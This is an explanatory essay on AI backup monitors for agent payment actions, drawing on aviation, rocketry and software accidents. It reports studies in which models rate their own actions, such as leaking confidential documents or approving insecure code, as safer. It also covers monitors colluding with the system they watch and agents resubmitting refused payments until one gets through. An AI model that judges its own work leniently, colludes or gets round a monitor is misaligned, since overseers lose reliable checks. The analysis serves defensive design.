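People disagree about which actions a backup should block. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement scored only 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A backup's measured error rate therefore depends partly on who decided which actions were dangerous.

### When a model judges its own actions

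The cheapest backup is to have the primary AI check its own work, for example by asking it, in the same conversation, whether a payment it has just prepared is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this works poorly, because models tend to judge an action as safer or more correct when the conversation makes it look like their own.

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had each model rate the same action under different conditions. In one, the action appeared in a new conversation as something that a user wanted checked. In the others, it appeared as the model's own work, either earlier in the conversation or in the same reply as the rating. The main tests covered:

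- fixes for real software problems, which the researchers could check by running tests
- insecure code that models had written after reading misleading comments in a project
- 200 situations that an agent might meet while using a computer, such as phishing emails
- simulated company emails in which the agent could leak confidential documents

When the model rated software fixes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen correct fix had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. This fell to 92% when the model had written the fix earlier in the conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The ratings of faulty fixes rose more than those of correct ones, so raising the pass mark would not fully solve the problem.

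The effect on decisions can be larger. In one insecure-code test, models were five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as their own. In the email test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Such extreme changes were rare, but those in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier paper on the same effect, found that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers had made them click it.

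Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. In a new conversation, the average rating usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. A separate copy of the primary therefore shows little extra leniency if it sees the action in a new conversation. Most of the models in the study are now old, and the tests were short, so the size of the bias in a current agent that has worked for hours is unknown.

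In the invoice example, asking the backup in the same conversation instead of a new one could make it worse than having no backup. Suppose it misses 8% of the primary's errors in a new conversation but is five times as likely to approve a bad payment in the same conversation, so it misses 40%. If it also wrongly blocks 0.4% of payments, at a cost of $20 each, the loss rises from 8.8 cents per payment to 12, compared with 10 cents without a backup.

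The company could easily overlook this bias in testing, because it appeared only when the model rated work it had actually produced. When the model rated fixes written by a different model, it was 99% accurate, even if the conversation presented the fixes as its own. A test on a fixed set of errors made by others would therefore not have revealed the bias.

Using a new conversation removes the leniency, but a fresh copy of the primary may still make the same mistakes. It may misread a part-paid invoice just as the primary did and therefore rate the overpayment as correct. A different model in a new conversation is safer if its accuracy is similar. Auto mode generally works this way, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the default backup for agents that often run on other Claude models. But if Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Anthropic usually has the agent's own model do the checking, so the company making the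 payments would need to find out which model is reviewing them.

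## Shared inputs, infrastructure and attackers

A backup that runs on a different model from the primary can still fail on the same payments, because one event can mislead or disable both. Suppose a fraudster gets into the invoice company's supplier records and replaces a supplier's bank account number. The primary looks up the number and pays that account. The backup checks the payment against the same record, finds a match and allows it. Neither system is faulty, and any two models would have done the same.

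Besides evidence, the two systems may share a specification, a computer, login credentials, a software update, a supplier or an attacker. Any of these can make both systems fail together, which adds to the risk from blind spots that models share through training.

### A floor under the loss

In the running example, the primary makes ten dangerous errors in 100,000 payments and the backup misses four. Suppose two of those four come from wrong supplier records that both systems read. No improvement to the backup's model will catch those two. If *s* is the share of the primary's errors that have a shared cause, and *m₀* is the backup's miss rate on the rest, then

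conditional miss rate = s + (1 − s)m₀

Here s is 20% and m₀ is 25%, which gives 40%. The table shows what happens as the company improves the model. False blocks stay at 0.4% of payments, and the loss without a backup is 10 cents per payment.

| Miss rate on errors without a shared cause | Conditional miss rate | Loss per payment, false block costs $5 | Loss per payment, false block costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
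| 25% | 40% | 6 cents | 12 cents |
| 12.5% | 30% | 5 cents | 11 cents |
| 0% | 20% | 4 cents | 10 cents |

If a false block costs $20, even a backup that catches everything it possibly could only breaks even.

The company would gain more by giving the existing backup its own source of bank details. If the backup then caught three-quarters of the record errors as well, it would miss 2.5 errors in 100,000 payments. At $5 per false block, the loss would be 4.5 cents per payment, which is lower than if the company halved the other misses instead. With both changes, the loss would be 3.25 cents, or 9.25 cents if a false block costs $20.

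Shared causes also tend to produce errors in bursts. A false account number affects every payment to that supplier until somebody notices. An average of two errors in 100,000 payments could come from one fraud that diverts 20 payments in every million. A trial on 10,000 payments would have about a 1% chance of including such a fraud, so the company could easily measure a miss rate of 25% without detecting the floor.

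### The same sensors or records

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth, Western Australia, when it suddenly pitched nose down and threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced it to false readings from one of three units that process sensor data.

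The aircraft had plenty of redundancy. Three sensors measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and each fed its own processing unit. Three main flight computers received data from all three units. Each computer had a command channel and a checking channel, with software from different teams. But both teams worked from the same specification, and every computer filtered out bad readings in the same way:

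1. The computer normally averaged the readings from units 1 and 2.
2. If either reading jumped too far from the middle value of the three, the computer ignored both and used its last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. It then accepted the next pair of readings without checking them against the third.

The computer would have ignored a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings had stayed wrong for more than a second. Unit 1's spikes were shorter, and one happened to be present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. It gave an angle of about 51 degrees when the true angle was about 2. The computer averaged the two, got 26 degrees, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

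The checking channel detected a discrepancy, but only because the two channels had sampled the readings at slightly different moments, according to the ATSB. Control passed to another computer, which ran identical software and received the same bad data. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft pitched down again while one of the replacement computers was in control. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design.

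Airbus designed the flawed filter to try to deal with a shared cause of error. Two of the three sensors sit close together on the right side of the aircraft, so when it flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong and outvote the correct one on the left. After this happened on a test flight in 1991, Airbus redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second memory. In its safety assessment, Airbus then identified only one way for bad sensor data to cause such a dive, a simultaneous failure of two units, and estimated the chance at less than one in a billion per flight hour.

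The dive near Learmonth was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, so it is weak evidence against using three sensors. It does give a reason to distrust very small estimates of the probability of joint failure, because the engineers' calculation covered only the one way of failing they had thought of. Airbus later redesigned the filter again.

AI checkers can also depend too heavily on one source. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that payment checkers that read the same record failed together, so independent evidence helped more than extra votes. Accountants have long applied this principle by matching an invoice against the order and the record of goods received, and by confirming a change of bank details through a separate channel.

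### The same specification

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It had two units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a function that both units had inherited from the earlier Ariane 4.

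The function aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after lift-off, so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its engineers left the function in because the software had worked well. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and one of the function's numbers grew too large for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. This caused an error, and the unit shut down.

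The backup unit failed first. The active unit failed for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. That makes sense for random hardware faults, because the other unit is probably healthy. The Board found that the Ariane programme had planned only for faults of this kind. But the fault was in the design, so the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. A company makes the same assumption if it responds to a crash in its AI backup by sending the payment to a second copy of that backup.

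A second unit from a different team might have saved the rocket, since that team might have stored the number in a larger format. The original engineers had protected four of the seven variables at risk but not this one, partly to limit the processor's workload. But both teams would have worked from a specification that left out Ariane 5's flight path, so neither would have had an obvious reason to expect such a large number. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for the planned flight would have exposed the problem. It also recommended that no sensor be allowed to "stop sending best effort data".

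A payment policy that never mentions instalments might be the invoice company's equivalent of the missing flight path. The primary pays the full balance, and a backup that checks payments against the same policy approves it.

### The same machine and the same update

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers it was protecting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million systems were affected. Part of the software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can start before malicious programs and block them, but where an error can also crash the whole machine.

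CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a small mismatch between a file of detection rules and the software that read it. CrowdStrike regularly sends out such files so that its software can detect new kinds of attack. One new rule examined a 21st item of data, but the software on each machine supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing item, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

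CrowdStrike had a validator that examined every new file before release, but it relied on the same definition file as the tool for writing rules. That file specified 21 items. The validator was built on the assumption that the software on each machine would supply all 21, so it approved the rule. Earlier tests had also missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to read it.

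A third weakness was that CrowdStrike did not release such files in stages. Crashes in a small first group of machines could have stopped the rollout, but instead the bad file caused a worldwide outage. About 99% of the Windows machines were back online after ten days. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, given customers more control over when they receive updates, and changed the software to supply all 21 items.

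If a company gives its primary AI and the backup a new payment policy at the same time, a mistake in the policy reaches both. The company could instead update the backup a week later, after checking how the primary handles the new policy, but until then the backup would wrongly block some payments that only the new policy allows.

Separate machines matter too. If the backup runs on the primary's computer, one crash or one intruder can disable both.

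### Credentials, suppliers and attackers

Two systems on separate machines may still use the same login. Suppose the backup keeps a list of approved account numbers, and the primary's login can edit that list. An attacker who takes over the primary could then add an account and pay it, and the backup would approve the theft even while working as designed.

If the primary and the backup both depend on one AI provider, an outage is less dangerous than a change that leaves the service running. No payments go out during an outage, but a new model version could make both systems more likely to accept what an invoice says. Buying from two vendors doesn't always prevent this, since both may have built their products on the same underlying model.

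But components from the same supplier don't always fail together. All three of the A330's data units were the same model from the same manufacturer. The fault that produced the false spikes occurred on three known occasions in over 128 million hours of operation, and each time it affected only one of the aircraft's units.

Attackers are harder to plan for, because they can look for cases that both systems miss. An unusual type of invoice that both models get wrong may almost never appear among ordinary errors, but a fraudster who discovers it can send only invoices of that type. The company can't learn much about this risk from a miss rate it measured on ordinary errors.

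Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose the backup misses 10% of the forged invoices that fool the primary, and each new version of a forgery has an independent chance of getting past it. The probability that at least one of ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the company treats blocked invoices as a warning and freezes payments to a supplier after three of them, the attacker gets only three attempts and the probability falls to 27%, even though the backup is no more accurate.

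### What nuclear and functional-safety rules require

US nuclear regulators have worried about shared causes of failure since at least 1969, when they asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for them. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital control systems, identifies three conditions that can make duplicate systems fail together: identical requirements or designs, identical software, and unnoticed dependencies between the systems. Unnoticed dependencies are a particular risk when the systems share networks, controllers or power supplies. Such a failure can cause a missed shutdown or an unnecessary one.

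The regulations behind this guidance require several kinds of separation:

- Natural events, maintenance and testing must not cause all the duplicate channels to lose their protective function.
- Designers must use different functions, components or operating principles "to the extent practical". One channel might respond to temperature, for example, and another to pressure.
- Designers must limit the connections between the protection system and the ordinary control system, so that these do not significantly impair safety.
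- The reactor must have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different principles, and one of them must use control rods.

The IEC 61508 standard for electronic safety systems also restricts running ordinary control and a safety function on the same equipment. Designers must treat all of that equipment as safety-related unless they can show that the two functions are sufficiently independent. The standard's checklist for estimating β, the share of failures with a common cause, lowers the estimate for measures such as routing cables separately, using different technologies and having different people maintain each channel.

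It is hard to tell how much separation is enough. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely digital common-cause failures are. A method exists for scoring a system's diversity, but nobody has benchmarked it, and the NRC warns against using it as the only justification for a design. A June 2026 report for the NRC still lists assessing common-cause failures among the challenges that digital systems introduce.

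Reviewers therefore rely on a different approach, which the NRC's guidance traces to a 1994 method. Designers assume that the digital systems have failed together and work out which parts of the plant need further protection. In 2023, the Commission also agreed to consider risk-based arguments, which may allow a plant to do without a diverse automatic backup.

### Applying the rules to AI

Assuming a joint failure is probably the most useful of these ideas for AI, because it requires no estimate of how often joint failures happen. The invoice company can assume that the primary and the backup have both approved a payment to a fraudster and ask what would limit the loss. The bank could, for example, cap payments to any new account number. If the cap cut the average cost of errors with a shared cause from $1,000 to $500, the floor in the running example would fall from 2 cents per payment to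 1 cent. The cap would work even if nobody detected the fraud, as long as neither AI's login could change it.

Most of the other separations have fairly direct equivalents:

| What the systems share | How both could fail | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Both read a false account number | The backup uses bank details that a clerk has confirmed by phone |
| Specification | The payment policy omits instalments | A different team writes the backup's rules, starting from what the company owes |
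| Machine or login | An intruder takes over the primary and changes the backup's settings | The backup has its own machine and login, which the primary cannot use |
| Update | A mistake in a new policy reaches both | The backup receives the policy later, after tests on past payments |
| Supplier | A new model version makes both more trusting | The company uses unrelated models and controls when each one changes |
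| Attacker | A fraudster finds an invoice that fools both | Repeated blocks freeze payments to the supplier |

Limiting the connection between the two systems is harder. A reactor's protection system can measure temperature and pressure for itself, so it needs little from the control system. An AI backup has to know what the primary is about to do, and that information may include text an attacker wrote. The company can narrow the connection by passing on only the amount, account number and invoice number. But a backup with less context may block more good payments, as Anthropic found when it showed its backup only the agent's actions.

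Separate evidence can also cause false blocks, because a second set of bank details will sometimes be out of date. In the running example, separate evidence reduces missed errors from 4 to 2.5 in 100,000 payments, which saves 1.5 cents per payment. If a false block costs $5, the change is worthwhile as long as outdated details cause the backup to block fewer than 30 additional good payments in 10,000. If a false block costs $20, the limit is 7.5 in 10,000.

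## When the backup's own intervention does the harm

In the running example, the backup correctly lets through more than 99% of good payments, yet nearly all of its blocks are mistakes. Among 10,000 payments there is one dangerous error, which the backup catches 60% of the time, and it also blocks 40 good payments. Only 0.6 of every 40.6 blocks, or 1.5%, stops a real error. In the symbols of the risk condition:

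P(error, given a block) = f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + g)

Here f is the primary's rate of dangerous errors, m is the share of them that the backup misses, and g is the share of all payments that it wrongly blocks. The result depends heavily on f, even if the backup stays exactly the same:

| Primary's dangerous errors | False blocks for each error caught | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
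| 1 in 100 payments | 0.7 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 667 | 0.15% |

In the running example, the backup would have to cut its false blocks from 400 to six per 100,000 payments for half of its blocks to be correct.

A backup that is usually wrong when it acts can still be worth having, as this one is when a false block costs $5. But if a false block did as much damage as a dangerous error, the company's loss would rise from 10 cents per payment without the backup to about $4 with it. Backups on aircraft can be close to this case, because an unnecessary dive can kill as many people as the stall it was meant to prevent.

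### What triggers the override

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida, rolled steeply left and right, and fell more than 3,000 feet. As this happened, the main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds, which the first officer said was "when the situation was at its gravest".

The US National Transportation Safety Board explained why in its *Safety Recommendation* (1998). The computers that drove the displays checked for unreliable data by measuring how fast the readings changed. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, they treated the data as possibly false, reset themselves and ran a test. Flight 903 really was rolling that fast, so the check, working as designed, removed correct information that the pilots badly needed.

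The emergency began before the displays went blank. The NTSB (1997) blamed the crew for letting the aircraft slow down until it stalled and for recovering badly. One passenger was seriously injured. But the case shows how a reasonable trigger can go wrong. A roll of 40 degrees per second is implausible in normal flight, so a limit at that value would cause false resets almost only when the aircraft is out of control and losing the displays is most dangerous.

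An average false-alarm rate doesn't show whether the false alarms fall on the cases where they do the most harm. Suppose that delaying a payment costs the invoice company $5 in 99% of cases, but $500 in the other 1%, when a large deal depends on the money arriving that day. If the backup's false blocks fell evenly on all payments, they would cost $9.95 each on average, and the total loss would be 8 cents per payment, still better than the 10 cents without a backup. But urgent payments tend to be unusual, so the backup may be more likely to block them. If they make up a tenth of its false blocks, the total loss is about 26 cents per payment, even though the overall rate of false blocks is still 0.4%.

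Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution on Flight 903, because surprising data is a poor sign of faulty data. They suggest alternatives such as checksums, extra digits sent with a reading so the receiver can tell whether it changed on the way. A checksum tests for corruption directly, so a violent roll does not affect it.

The trigger for the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software relied on too little evidence. MCAS could push the nose down without any action by the pilots if the wing appeared to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. A false reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019.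 The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than a few degrees. Two sensors are not enough to identify the faulty one, but inaction is safe for this backup because pilots can fly the 737 MAX safely without MCAS. A genuine case can now go uncorrected if one sensor fails at the same time, but that is far rarer than a single bad sensor.

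### Silencing a backup to avoid false alarms

Engineers who worry about false interventions may make a backup too reluctant to intervene. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 with 311 people on board was flying from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines ran out of fuel. A few minutes later, a second began to lose power. The aircraft was still carrying more than 25 tonnes of fuel, but the automatic system had stopped moving it into the tanks that feed the engines.

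*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a failure involving the two computers that managed an aircraft's fuel. The healthier computer was supposed to be in charge. The one in charge lost its ability to operate the pumps and valves or send warnings, but the other did not take over, probably because it had rated its own health as even worse. The first warning should have appeared nearly eight hours before an engine stopped.

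A separate device also measured the fuel and could signal a low level. The aircraft's warning computer received this signal but used it only if both fuel computers had failed, and at least one still appeared to be working. Judging by how fast the tank was emptying, the signal would have come more than 20 minutes before the engine stopped. That would have left the pilots plenty of time to move the fuel by hand, as they eventually did before landing safely in Amsterdam.

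The AAIB gives no reason for this design. Littlewood and Rushby think a plausible reason is that the fuel computers had more sensor data and could measure the level more accurately, so ignoring the cruder device would prevent false alarms. If so, the design was a poor choice, because pilots can check a false low-fuel warning in a few minutes, while a missed one can lead to the loss of an engine. The design also let the backup's warning through only when the primary appeared to have failed, so a fuel computer that failed undetected disabled both.

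False alarms had also already led crews to treat fault messages as routine. The fuel computers produced these messages on about half of all flights, mostly because two of their internal processors drifted out of step. Crews reset the computers and carried on. When one computer failed to reset that evening, the pilots were no more concerned than before.

The AAIB (2005) recommended that the backup signal should always trigger a warning, whatever the state of the fuel computers. It later asked regulators to require an independent low-fuel warning on large airliners. European rules already required low-fuel warnings on helicopters and small aeroplanes.

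Uber's self-driving test car is a deadlier example. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. The NTSB told the US Senate that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it "removed a layer of safety redundancy".

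Uber had also restrained its own system. When the software detected an emergency, it held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms that would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The car's data recorded the result:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
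| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change erased the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator, who had been looking down until about a second before impact, took the wheel |

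The car hit her at 39 mph. By the time the software detected the emergency, the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. Based on the recorded speeds, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph if the brakes had acted at once. But Uber also limited how sharply braking could build up, and with that limit the speed would have been nearer 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake even when it can't prevent a collision, and to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

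Both designs reduced false interventions by weakening the backup's response to every alarm, including the real ones. A better trigger would separate the two.

### Acting at the last moment

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which rescued the unconscious student over Arizona, has this better kind of trigger. Fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose. A backup that took over whenever the ground was close would ruin ordinary training flights, and pilots would switch it off. The system's designers therefore required it first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent crashes.

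The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. It compares this path with a digital terrain map and takes over only when the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground. In flight tests, pilots who were aware of the ground nearly always began to pull up at least about a second and a half before the last possible moment, so an automatic recovery that starts later than that seldom interrupts a pilot who would have recovered without help.

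The F-16's system waits only as long as its own manoeuvre will still work, whereas Uber's software waited a fixed second regardless of how much time was left. The F-16 system has saved at least ten pilots since the US Air Force began fitting it in 2014. It can still fail if the map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong, or if a damaged aircraft cannot pull up as predicted.

Hobbs and colleagues, who described the Arizona rescue, cite the system as an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted backup constrains a primary as it runs. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex primary controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a simple backup controller that they can, and a switch between them.

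The switch relies on the recovery region, R, from which the backup controller can always keep the system safe. Many times a second, the switch does the following:

1. It takes the command that the primary proposes.
2. It predicts the state that the system would be in after one step of that command, allowing for the worst disturbance expected.
3. If that state is still in R, it passes the command on.
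4. If not, it uses the backup controller's command.

If the system starts in R, it can never leave. The switch has checked that each command from the primary will keep it there, and the backup's commands keep it there by the definition of R. This holds however badly the primary behaves, so engineers need to verify only the backup, the switch and the prediction.

A car approaching an obstacle gives the simplest example. If the car is travelling at speed v, can slow down at rate a and takes time T to begin braking, it is in R as long as its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

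d ≥ vT + v²/(2a)

At 44 mph, with braking of 7 metres per second squared and a delay of a tenth of a second, the car needs about 30 metres to stop. In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency when the car was about 22 metres from the woman, already outside the region from which it could stop in time.

In this design, false interventions come from cautious assumptions in the formula. If engineers allow for a slippery road by assuming braking of only 4 metres per second squared, the car must brake when an obstacle is 50 metres away. On a dry road, many of those stops would be unnecessary, because the pedestrian would have crossed or the primary would have braked later. A more cautious assumption doesn't weaken the safety proof, but it makes the car more irritating to ride in. Better knowledge of the road would reduce both the risk of unnecessary stops and the risk of braking too late.

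Some runtime-assurance systems change the primary's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. In the case where the AI agent tried to pay two suppliers $32,800, a Simplex backup would refuse the payments. A backup that makes the smallest necessary change would reduce them to the approved $11,480, so the suppliers would still be paid on time.

For payments, R is just the rule that a supplier never receives more than the total owed, and the backup controller holds the money. For an agent that writes emails or edits software, R is as hard to define as any other rule about such work.

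### How much the override should do

A backup can respond to the same suspicion in several ways, and stronger responses need better evidence. If p is the probability that a payment is bad, c1 is the cost of letting a bad one through and c2 is the cost of overriding a good one, then an override reduces the expected loss only if

p > c2 / (c1 + c2)

With c1 at $1,000, the company could use these limits:

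| Response | Cost if the payment was good | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment until a clerk clears it | $5 | 0.5% |
| Hold it long enough to cause a late fee | $20 | 2% |
| Freeze all payments to the supplier | $200 | 17% |
| Cancel the order | $1,000 | 50% |

When the backup in the running example blocks a payment, the probability of a real error is 1.5% on average, which justifies only a short hold. Letting the same backup cancel orders would turn a useful system into a very expensive one, even though its accuracy would stay the same.

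The time available matters as much as the harm an intervention could do. Pausing is harmless only if the process can wait. A payment can, but Uber's car travelled almost 20 metres during its one-second pause. Handing the decision to a person works if that person has time to understand the problem. The A340's pilots would have had more than 20 minutes after a backup warning, so a chime and a message would have been enough. Uber's operator got an alert a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to prevent the crash. When the remaining time is shorter than a person's reaction time, a backup can help only by acting on its own.

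### Who prevails in a conflict

When two systems can both act, they can create a danger that neither poses alone. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the controller. The two TCAS units coordinate so that if one crew gets an instruction to climb, the other gets an instruction to descend.

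The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives a timeline of the collision between the two aircraft. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb", but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

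The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. TCAS would have sent the Tupolev up and the Boeing down, while the controller would have had the Tupolev descend and the Boeing stay level. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

Both crews were following their airlines' training. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first and treated TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing's operator told its pilots to follow TCAS. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, and investigators thought pilots could take this to mean the controller had priority. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German investigation agency BFU, lists incomplete and partly contradictory rules about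 TCAS among the causes.

Controllers' instructions had conflicted with TCAS orders before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Just after the 747 began its descent, its TCAS ordered a climb, but the crew kept following the controller and flew towards a DC-10 that was descending on its own TCAS's order. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. John Law, who managed the European air traffic agency's work on these systems, was preparing a safety bulletin when the Überlingen collision happened. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) describes another case in which a controller's instruction opposed a TCAS order, and urges all crews to follow TCAS.

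After Überlingen, the German investigators asked for an international rule that TCAS orders take priority over the controller's. This ranking makes sense because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, while the controller may be speaking to only one. TCAS also gives orders only when other ways of keeping aircraft apart appear to have failed. At high altitude, that is about 35 seconds before the closest approach, which is too late for a discussion.

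Still, a backup should not always prevail. TCAS deserves priority because it has better information about the immediate conflict than the people it overrules. On the 737 MAX, MCAS was acting on one bad sensor, while the pilots could see from their other instruments that the aircraft was not stalling. MCAS also had far too much power to act on that bad reading.

The investigators also recommended sending TCAS orders to controllers automatically. Seven seconds after TCAS had ordered a climb, the Zurich controller repeated his instruction to descend, because his screen didn't show TCAS orders. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but by then he was busy with another aircraft at a different workstation.

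The invoice company could have a similar problem if it added a third AI to prevent late fees. That agent might find a payment on hold, notice that it is due today and release it. The supplier would then get the wrong amount even though the backup had correctly held the payment. The company needs a fixed rule for which action takes priority, for example that a hold overrides a release unless a clerk decides otherwise. Every agent that can move money also needs to receive notice of the hold and the reason for it.

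### How control returns

An override also needs a clear stopping point. The original MCAS stopped pushing the nose down when the pilots used the trim switches on their control wheels to bring it back up. But it started again five seconds after they released the switches if the faulty reading was still there, so each correction could be followed by another push. Boeing's revision allows only one push each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling back.

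The F-16's system gives control back as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, and the pilot can overrule it during the manoeuvre. That works because one pull-up ends the danger, and it is easy to see that the danger is over. If a backup returns control at the same boundary where it took over, the primary may cross that boundary again at once, and the two will keep switching. Engineers usually avoid this by requiring a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking over. A car's backup might start braking when it has 30 metres of room left and return control only when it has 50.

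AI agents can get into the same kind of loop. An agent whose payment has been refused may change the wording and submit it again. Like a fraudster's retries, these give a bad payment more chances to get through. If the backup judges each attempt afresh, its 40% miss rate gives a bad payment a 78% chance of getting through within three attempts. If the payment is good and the backup is consistently wrong, the agent can keep resubmitting it and the backup can keep refusing it for hours. The limits on consecutive refusals in Claude Code and Codex break such loops by bringing in a person or ending the agent's turn. For invoices, attaching the hold to the invoice itself would be safer still, because a new request for the same invoice could not remove it.

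Agents can also block each other without disagreeing. In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, described running many agents on one project. Each agent had to lock a task before working on it, so that no two would do the same work. Some held their locks too long or never released them, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. A backup that puts payments on hold creates the same kind of lock, so each hold needs an owner and a deadline, after which a person decides whether to release the payment. The payment should not go through automatically at the deadline, because a primary could then defeat the backup by waiting.

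## When the backup sides with the system it watches

A backup may recognise that a payment is wrong and approve it anyway. This is collusion: the backup withholds an override that it should make because it favours the primary or has coordinated with it. In a shared mistake, by contrast, the backup never notices the error. (The leniency that models show towards their own actions is closer to a mistake, because it changes how risky the action looks to them.)

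Suppose the backup detects a share *d* of the primary's dangerous errors, and lets through a share *w* of the errors it has detected. Then

conditional miss rate = (1 − d) + d·w

In the running example, d is 60% and w is zero, which gives 40%. The table shows the loss per payment as w rises, for this backup and for a better detector. A false block costs $5, and without a backup the company loses 10 cents per payment.

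| Share of detected errors let through | Loss if the backup detects 60% | Loss if the backup detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 cents | 3 cents |
| 25% | 7.5 cents | 5.25 cents |
| 50% | 9 cents | 7.5 cents |
| All | 12 cents | 12 cents |

A backup that detects 90% of errors but lets half of those through stops only 45% of errors, so it costs the company more than one that detects 60% and blocks them all. Yet it would score far higher on any test that only measures how well it identifies wrong payments. The usual fixes for shared mistakes, such as separate bank details, improve detection but may not change w.

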